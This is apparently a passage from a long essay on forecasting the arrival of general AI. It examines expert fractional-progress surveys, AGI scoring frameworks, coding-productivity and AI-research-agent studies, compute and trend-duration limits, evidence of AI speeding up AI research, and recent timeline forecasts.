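Many of Fodor's examples involve models from 2024 or earlier, and later models may not make the same mistakes. The case for validating benchmarks doesn't depend on those examples, and mathematics now has something close to a validation. Fodor wrote that FrontierMath problems might require insight from people but not from AI, particularly since the test checks only the final answer. Epoch AI has since collected 50 unsolved research problems whose solutions a program can check, and by September 2026 it listed six as solved by AI. Together with the machine-checked proofs of 2026, this suggests that high scores on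 mathematics tests did carry over to mathematical research. Nobody has comparable evidence on whether they carry over to running a team.

### Asking experts for the fraction

Researchers can also estimate the distance directly, without a benchmark. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Robin Hanson asked how far AI had come in 20 years compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities. Hanson, an economist who had once worked in AI, guessed 5–10% for his former specialty, the use of probability.

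Over the next five years Hanson put the question to about 15 other experts. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing, and Wendy Hall less than 1% for computer-assisted training. Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, because a field redefined around its successes will always seem to have made great progress.

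If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and keeps the same pace, then:

years left = T × (1 − f) / f

An answer of 5% over 20 years leaves 380 years to go, 10% leaves 180 and 20% leaves 80. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied this method to all of Hanson's answers and got a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. An answer of 5% given in 2012 produces this figure, since eight of the 380 years had passed by 2020. The calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant rate and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

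Hanson's sample was also small and informal. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making foundation, describes it as the people Hanson happened to ask. AI Impacts ran a larger survey in 2016, and its results depended heavily on how long respondents had worked in their subfields:

| Respondents | Median years left, from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, at least 20 years in the field | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years (8 people) | 142 |
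| 2016 survey, at least 10 years (38 people) | 86 |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107 people) | 36 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years (69 people) | 24 |

Acceleration could explain much of this pattern. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in 15 years and another 10% in the next five. A researcher who was there for all 20 years saw 15% covered and calculates that 113 years are left. A colleague who joined for the last five calculates 42 years. They agree about what happened and where the field now stands, but they average over different periods. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating.

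### The compute that each step would need

A more serious problem with the 372-year figure is that "the same pace" could include the same growth in compute. Between 1992 and 2012, while Hanson's field covered its 5–10%, the compute available to AI researchers grew about 1,000-fold. If that growth repeated every 20 years, it would happen 18.6 times in 372 years, and compute would grow by a factor of about 10^56 before AI reached human level.

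A more careful estimate, which treats economic growth and the falling price of compute separately, gives a growth factor of about 10^53. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, the final training run would take 10^76 FLOP. Cotra's evolution anchor, an estimate of the compute evolution used to produce human intelligence, is 10^41 FLOP, so a forecast that requires 10^35 times more must contain an error.

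The same reasoning works for any fraction. If a field needed n orders of magnitude of compute to cover a fraction f of the distance, and every equal step needs the same multiple, then:

orders of magnitude left = n × (1 − f) / f

If seven orders of magnitude more compute took a field 5% of the way, the remaining 95% would take another 133 at the same rate. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody will ever build a computer that does 10^133 times as much computation as today's.

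One way to avoid this absurd result is to drop the assumption that equal percentages need equal multiples of compute, since the later percentages might need much smaller multiples. If the share covered starts at 5% and doubles every five years, it reaches 100% in about 22 years instead of 380. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees, yet most people would say an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was still a long way from human level. An expert might likewise put a field at 20% when it needs only a little more compute to reach 100%. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that some respondents may have expected steady exponential growth without calling it acceleration, in which case their answers would fit this pattern better than a straight line.

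The other way out is to deny that compute was ever the bottleneck. If a lack of ideas was holding AI back, the 1,000-fold increase did little to produce the 5%, and the next 5% need not take another such increase. Hanson's estimate of centuries could then still be right. This argument was easier to believe in 2012 than it is now, after a decade in which compute has clearly improved models at many tasks. It also counts against the distance-travelled view, because if what remains is a shortage of ideas, gains that came from compute don't show how large that shortage is.

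### A percentage score for general AI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic fraction. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing over a century of human test results to see which abilities correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without using this research.

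The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and a score of 100% means general AI. Graders check whether a model can do tasks adapted from human tests, such as recalling a story or finding the rule behind a pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
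| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases. A straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in early 2029.

The rows of the table don't support that line. All of the gain came from seven abilities, which have only 20 points left between them. If GPT-5's successors got full marks in all seven but made no progress on memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, the total would stop at 77%. A third of the gain came from vision and hearing, because GPT-4 could not process images or sound in this test. Adding a new kind of input gives a large one-off rise, and there may not be many more kinds to add.

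The reading and writing score provides a rough check on Hanson's method. Cardie's answer for natural language in 2013 implied that the field would need another 80 years, until about 2093. By this measure, in 2025 GPT-5 read and wrote as well as an educated adult. Cardie's field includes more than these tasks, but that is unlikely to explain an error of nearly 70 years.

The total also depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4 would score 15% and GPT-5 would score 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. If the weakest ability set the total in the same way, both models would score zero, because neither can store new long-term memories. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that a model could score 90% while having a form of amnesia. They recommend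 reporting all ten scores instead of only the total, which is good advice but means there is no longer a single distance to general AI.

The memory score is also contentious because Hendrycks and colleagues don't count external tools such as search, which they regard as workarounds that hide a weakness. *a bad definition of agi*, a critical forum post, asks why written-out reasoning doesn't count as a workaround too, since a model uses its skill with language to make up for weak logic. The post also argues that a real general AI could fail the test, for instance if it consisted of several simple parts that were intelligent only together. The complaint about tools is fair if the aim is to forecast what AI can do. An employer would not care whether an assistant remembered a client's preferences or looked them up, as long as it did so reliably.

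It is also unclear whether tests designed for people measure the same thing in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls this an open question that validation on human subjects can't answer. GPT-5's scores give some reason for concern, because they combine perfect marks in mathematics with an inability to form new memories, a combination few adults have. The theory describes how abilities vary among people. If abilities combine so differently in AI models, the ten that cover the human mind well might leave out something that every human test-taker has and models lack.

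Some critics doubt that there is a single destination. *agi considered harmful*, another forum post, asks readers to imagine people in the nineteenth century awaiting an "artificial general machine". Machines soon dug holes and bent metal far better than any person but only equalled people at some other tasks. No single date marked the arrival of general machinery. A forecaster can still choose a definition and ask when AI will meet it, but the distance depends on that definition. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation, so a model could reach 100% and still fall short of a definition based on jobs.

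### From written code to finished software

If benchmark gains carry over to real work, the effect should be easiest to see in programming, where tests and training are most developed. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It covered autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own.

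Developers who adopt AI tools early may be busier or keener than others. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active over 12 weeks at the same time of year, but one year earlier. Using the earlier year avoided comparing adopters with people who were using AI privately. Before adoption, the two groups followed similar trends. The estimated effects of using all three kinds of tool were:

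| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. In their model, each stage combines output from the stage before with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. If the two inputs start out equal and count equally, this gives:

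output = (0.5 × X^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

X is the input from the earlier stage and H is human effort. Doubling X raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

The effect on users seems smaller still. New apps have become more common in several large app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four stores that Demirer and colleagues examined. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

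The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. It leaves out software that companies write for internal use, measures quality only indirectly, and measures what people produce with AI rather than what AI can do. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a gain in coding brings an equal gain in useful software.

AI could have covered much of the distance even if output has risen only a little. When the stages that still need humans limit output, large improvements in AI have little effect until AI can do those stages too. Output could then rise very quickly. A 30% increase in releases therefore doesn't show whether AI needs one more ability or many.

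### Research without a scoring rule

Kapoor and Narayanan, who criticised scaling forecasts in 2024, later helped run a more direct test of whether AI can do a whole job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The original papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

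The agents did almost all the engineering by themselves. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, because they found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed.

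The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers of their drafts raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again with a better experiment.

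These results are evidence against the premise that gains carry over to untested abilities. In other studies that Kirgis and colleagues list, agents have beaten human experts at making small language models train faster and at similar tasks with a fixed score. An agent can improve a score by trying many changes and keeping the ones that work, but it can't use that method to decide which experiment would answer an open question. Improvement on the scored tasks was therefore a poor guide to how badly the agents would do at the rest of the job.

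The evidence is still thin. There were only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study, as is Newman. These are sources of bias, though the agents' own AI reviewers also rejected the papers. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original software is less likely to explain them. Neither model is among the strongest available in late 2026.

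Many published papers also take months of work and several rounds of criticism from colleagues, so six days may be too short for a fair comparison with people. But the agents left much of their budget unused and chose their main approach early, so more time or money would have helped only if they had known how to use it.

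## How long the trends can last, and what forecasters conclude

To predict when general AI will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how fast AI is progressing, how far it still has to go, and whether the pace will last. Compute and capability can't grow exponentially forever, but past growth gives very little indication of when they will slow.

### Why early data can't locate the bend

An S-shaped curve with a ceiling K has the formula:

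y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here r is the early growth rate and m is the midpoint, when y reaches half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost an exponential:

y ≈ K × e^(−rm) × e^(rt)

Early data can determine the growth rate r and the product K × e^(−rm), but not the ceiling K and the midpoint m separately. A curve with a ceiling about 1,000 times higher and a midpoint ten doubling times later is almost identical at first.

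The S-curve falls below the exponential slowly. When a quantity on the S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, it is 1% below the exponential, and at 10% of its ceiling it is 10% below. If it initially doubles every four months, it reaches 10% of its ceiling about 13 months before the curve's midpoint. METR's time horizons are uncertain by much more than 10%, so their growth would still look exponential a year before the midpoint. For the same reason, an S-curve fitted to those horizons in February 2026 could imply a ceiling that new models soon passed.

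### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) proposes that, by default, we should expect a trend nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. He calls this rule Lindy's Law and illustrates it with a geyser. If the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, it would be a remarkable coincidence to walk past in the final hour before the next eruption, but if it erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour would be quite likely.

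The arithmetic assumes that we are looking at a random point in the trend's life. If it has lasted T years so far, then:

P(it lasts at least s more years) = T / (T + s)

Alexander dates the current era of scaling to 2019, so the trend's age, T, is seven years. The chance that it lasts at least seven more years is 7/14, or 50%. Seven more years is therefore the median, though Alexander calls it the average, which is infinite under this formula. The chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two years is about 22%. The 90% interval for the time remaining runs from about four months to 133 years.

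The answer also depends on what counts as one trend. Time horizons began doubling roughly every four months in 2024. That faster trend was about two years old in May 2026, so under the rule, it had a 50% chance of ending within the next two years. Forecasters who treat reasoning models as a new trend will therefore be much less confident that it will last than those who treat them as part of an older one.

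Alexander lists several forecasters who predicted the end of a trend too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power. The examples show that a trend's eventual end is no reason to expect it to end now. But Alexander chose them because they were wrong in this way, so they don't show how often trends continue. His post also describes the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at around 3,500 km/h.

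The main objection is that known limits should override the rule, and Alexander agrees that understanding a process is better than treating it as a mystery. We can forecast an epidemic better if we know how many people are still susceptible. For compute, we know a good deal about the costs. If the cost of the largest training run keeps rising 3.5× a year, it will rise about 6,400-fold in seven years. GPT-6 Astra is estimated to cost $500 million to $1 billion, so the largest run would cost $3 trillion to $6 trillion by then. It would be strange to give the trend a 50% chance of lasting another seven years just because it has already lasted seven.

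The rule is more reasonable for capability, since nobody fully understands why scaling works and new methods can bring gains without much more compute. But a forecaster who thinks past gains depended on compute should still account for the limits on compute.

### How long a new paradigm might take

Alexander uses the same rule against the argument that general AI must be far away because language models can't become it. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he grants that general AI may need a new paradigm and asks how big the change has to be. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the Transformer to 2017. The rule then gives a median wait of nine years for another advance as big as the Transformer and sixteen years for one as big as deep learning.

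The formula also gives a 25% chance of a much shorter wait, less than a third of the time already elapsed. That is three years for the Transformer and about five for deep learning. On this argument, even someone certain that language models are a dead end should give a 25% chance that a replacement arrives by about 2029 or 2031.

Alexander argues that advances tend to keep arriving at about the same intervals even if discoveries get harder, because fields also gain researchers. Alexander also thinks a new method could be developed faster than the Transformer, which took five years to lead to ChatGPT, because most of that time was spent scaling up and developers have already built the compute.

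A sceptic could fairly reply that the rule predicts the next advance of a given size, which may not supply what general AI lacks. An invention as important as the Transformer might make models far cheaper to train without enabling them to learn from a few examples. If only half of such inventions would solve the problem, the 25% chance falls to little more than 12%.

Long waits are also quite common under the rule. In Alexander's list, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early neural network, from modern deep learning. A forecaster applying the rule in 1977 would have predicted a median wait of ten more years, but the actual wait was 33. The rule puts the probability of a wait at least that long at 23%.

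Alexander also expects that if scaling stalls, developers will spend a few months trying ideas they already have, find one that works and continue at the old rate. Something like this happened when reasoning training replaced pretraining as the main source of gains. 80,000 Hours counts a new driver of progress every year or two, and a more fundamental advance about every ten years. But developers can only recover this quickly if researchers already have the idea they need, and people who expect a long wait doubt that they do.

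### Money, chips, power and data

80,000 Hours expects the main inputs to AI progress to keep growing quickly until at least 2028, then to run into several limits around the same time.

Money may not be the tightest constraint. Large technology companies are already building data centres that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2028. Another hundredfold increase would require trillions of dollars. Leading AI companies together earn about $100 billion a year, and their revenue has more than tripled each year. If that growth continued for four years, their combined revenue would reach about $10 trillion, just under a tenth of today's world GDP. Companies could then afford the investment, but AI would soon have to become useful enough to earn that much.

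Chips are harder to buy in such quantities. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and they already take up about half of its most advanced production capacity. Until now, AI chip production could grow faster than chip production as a whole by taking capacity from mobile phones. One more doubling would use up the remaining capacity. More chips would then require new factories and more lithography machines, which print the circuits and come from a single company, ASML.

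According to 80,000 Hours, chip production might grow only 20% a year from 2029, even with ASML working at full capacity. If chips also improve by 30% a year, total compute would grow by a factor of about 1.56 (1.2 × 1.3) each year, compared with about 3 now. 80,000 Hours estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five.

Electricity could hold back growth too. At current levels of chip sales, AI would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would raise that share to 40%. Building enough power plants is possible but slow, and regulation could make it slower.

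High revenue could loosen some of these limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in the last five years, and could invest far more if its customers were earning trillions. But factories, power stations and lithography machines would still take time to build, so the limits could cause delays of several years.

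Data limits progress mainly on skills that software can't score, which may still need data from people or from long experiments. Research talent could also run short. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 by March 2025, and no field can keep growing tenfold every four years for long. If growth in both compute and the research workforce slows dramatically, 80,000 Hours expects two years of progress to take five to seven years.

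The evidence supports a slowdown around 2030 better than it supports the claim that general AI must arrive by then or not for a long time. Compute that grows 1.5× a year still grows tenfold in under six years. The 80,000 Hours article gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario, in which AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, 30% to a medium one before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It adds that these figures can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

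### What slower compute would do to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker published in November 2025, estimates how much a slowdown in compute would delay progress on METR's tasks. Their model begins with two assumptions:

H = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

H is the 50% time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The parameter λ sets how much algorithmic progress speeds up with more experiments, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

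Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Therefore:

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E

Steady algorithmic progress needs a steadily growing supply of experiments, and if compute growth halves, algorithmic progress eventually halves too. These are continuous growth rates, so halving compute growth means going from 4× a year to 2× a year, at which point compute takes two years to quadruple instead of one.

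The model then assumes that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. If a 1% rise in effective compute raises the horizon by γ%, the result is:

growth rate of H = γ × (1 + λ / β) × growth rate of compute

Horizon growth is proportional to compute growth as long as γ stays constant. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker infer that γ stays constant because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

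The paper's estimates are about 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, which make the horizon's growth rate about 0.89 times that of compute. If compute grows 4× a year, horizons grow 3.4× and double every 6.8 months, close to METR's original trend of seven months. If compute grows only 2× a year, horizons take 13.5 months to double.

To test whether γ is constant, the three researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. Correcting for inefficient choices of model size raised this to 95%. The fit is reasonably good over about four orders of magnitude, but it comes from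 only two families, and the gains seemed to weaken for the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which imply that growth will slow from about 2028. Under those projections, a month-long horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone is further away, so more of the growth needed to reach it comes after the slowdown. Suppose horizons double every six months for two years and once a year after that. Reaching a goal four doublings away still takes two years, but a goal eight doublings away takes six years instead of four, and a goal twelve doublings away takes ten instead of six.

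The delays grow in a version of the model where γ falls as AI models get larger. The delay to a week-long horizon at 50%, for example, rises from two years to seven. Adding human researchers as another input to algorithmic progress makes little difference. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model.

The model assumes that compute limits research, which rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. The seven-year delay therefore can't be evidence against such a takeoff. If thousands of AI researchers could find better algorithms without many more experiments, algorithms could keep improving while compute growth slowed.

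Another problem with the model is that horizons have grown faster since 2024 without a matching rise in the growth of training compute, which doesn't fit a constant ratio between the two. Early gains from reinforcement learning that took little compute may have raised the ratio temporarily, in which case the model could still describe what happens once those gains run out. But horizons are already ahead of the paper's trend, and a slowdown in compute growth won't delay milestones reached before it starts.

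### AI that speeds up AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat AI research as a feedback loop. Whitfill is one of the co-authors. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and greater effort produces better algorithms. The paper asks when this loop would make progress accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. The condition is:

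return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The return to research also accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If the product of the terms is 0.6, an initial improvement leads to a second that is 60% as large, then a third that is 36% as large as the first, and so on. The improvements keep shrinking, and their total approaches 2.5 times the first. If the product is 1.1, each improvement is larger than the last and progress accelerates.

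Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. Over ten points, gains of 9% would multiply productivity by about 2.4, and gains of 15% would multiply it by about four. By these estimates, the feedback was not yet strong enough to meet the condition in September 2026, though the researchers call their calculation rough and find that the gain per point has been rising.

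Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. AI could run out of compute for experiments, or depend on people to judge which experiments matter. It might also improve only part of the process. If two stages of training use equal amounts of compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the total falls by only about half.

The paper also distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. AI could rapidly get better at writing code and improving algorithms without improving as quickly at running a business. Fast feedback would then speed the arrival of an automated AI researcher more than that of general AI.

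METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provided new evidence on the strength of feedback. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the team found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

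The size of the acceleration is quite uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting acceleration. The case for lasting acceleration therefore depends partly on unreleased models.

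Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. His reasons are understandable, but the redactions leave forecasters relying on METR's judgement of how much of the acceleration is due to AI, which is the claim that matters most to them.

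Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks AI must speed up researchers far more than twofold to double the pace of progress (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She reasons that compute growth hasn't changed, so the whole increase has to come from algorithms. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the number of experiments stays fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour.

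Cotra gives a range of four to nine times for the initial speed-up in labour, and about ten times now, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff who use its best internal model report being about 12 times as productive. This agreement is weak evidence, because the staff reports come from informal polls and people are poor judges of how long work would have taken without help.

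Progress at twice the old rate also doesn't show that the feedback condition holds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that a system can progress quickly without its progress feeding on itself. If AI assistance makes research twice as fast but then stops improving, discoveries will still get harder and the pace will fall. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence that the feedback loop is getting stronger, though not a direct measurement of its strength.

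### Forecasts from the same trends

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made some of the earliest predictions. One of its milestones is the automated coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

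The group changed its forecasts again after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. They define such a researcher roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

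Other forecasts are much later:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

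The median in the last row assumes that general AI arrives before 2100. The typical expert on the panel gave an 80% chance of that happening, by that row's definition of general AI. Half of that probability falls before 2050, so the panel's overall chance of arrival by 2050 is only about 40%, and its unconditional median is later than 2050.

The forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. An automated coder could exist years before an AI that beats strong professionals in every office job, so Kokotajlo's date doesn't contradict the panel's. The Metaculus question includes robotics, which the other two don't require. Metaculus also has a question on "weakly general AI", with a median of August 2028, about four years earlier than its median for the question that includes robotics.

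Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were two years apart in April, even though they meant the same milestone and used the same data. Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of about a year. Claude Opus 4.6's was 70 minutes, so reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 10.7 doublings. That would take 43 months at Kokotajlo's rate and 48 at Lifland's, so the difference in speed explains only about five months of the gap.

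Those 43 months would end in late 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median, so his forecast also depends on doublings getting faster. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that people disagree strongly about this, and that no one knows which horizon an automated coder would need. In August they therefore began to prefer a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. The forecast then depends on how far productivity, rather than the time horizon, still has to rise, but companies' reports of their own productivity are not very reliable either.

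Disagreement about how long the trends will last matters more for distant milestones. A forecast of an automated coder by 2028 doesn't depend on compute growing quickly in the 2030s, but a forecaster who thinks general AI requires ten more orders of magnitude of compute has to assume that growth continues. That forecaster could accept every recent measurement of how fast the trends are moving and still give a date in the 2050s. The November forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown. Developers paused some training in 2026 and several of their leaders called for a slower pace, so even a correct forecast of what was technically possible could miss the actual date.

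When AI speeds up AI research, the feedback can also turn a modest disagreement into a large one. AI's remaining weaknesses might disappear within a year or two of an automated coder if the feedback is strong enough, but could last for decades if it's weak or narrow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the AI Futures Project's November update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

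Sarma and colleagues find that people still disagree substantially when they share the same definitions and information. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### How earlier forecasts have done

The AI Futures Project's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then improves rapidly to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the rapid improvement would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario was too fast, but its quantitative predictions were much closer to what happened than a forecast of no progress would have been.

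The group's later model erred in the other direction. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

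One of the group's new forecasts keeps only the runs of its old model that match the estimated speed-up, which gives a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. But the speed-up is so surprising under the old model that the model may be wrong, in which case its rare fast runs are a poor guide to what happens next. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May makes the forecast slower. Simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but they rely on much of the same information from Anthropic, so they provide less support than the same number of independent forecasts would.

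Survey forecasts have also changed quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Such large changes suggest that the earlier answers were not well grounded, but they don't show that the new ones are too early or too late.

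Recent forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress more often than they have overestimated it. 80,000 Hours underestimated progress on FrontierMath, and Cotra underestimated gains in algorithmic efficiency, though *AI 2027* overestimated the speed of progress. Researchers can check such forecasts within a year or two, but they can't yet check forecasts of how much capability general AI requires. A forecaster with an excellent record on benchmarks could still misjudge that requirement and be wrong by decades about when general AI will arrive.
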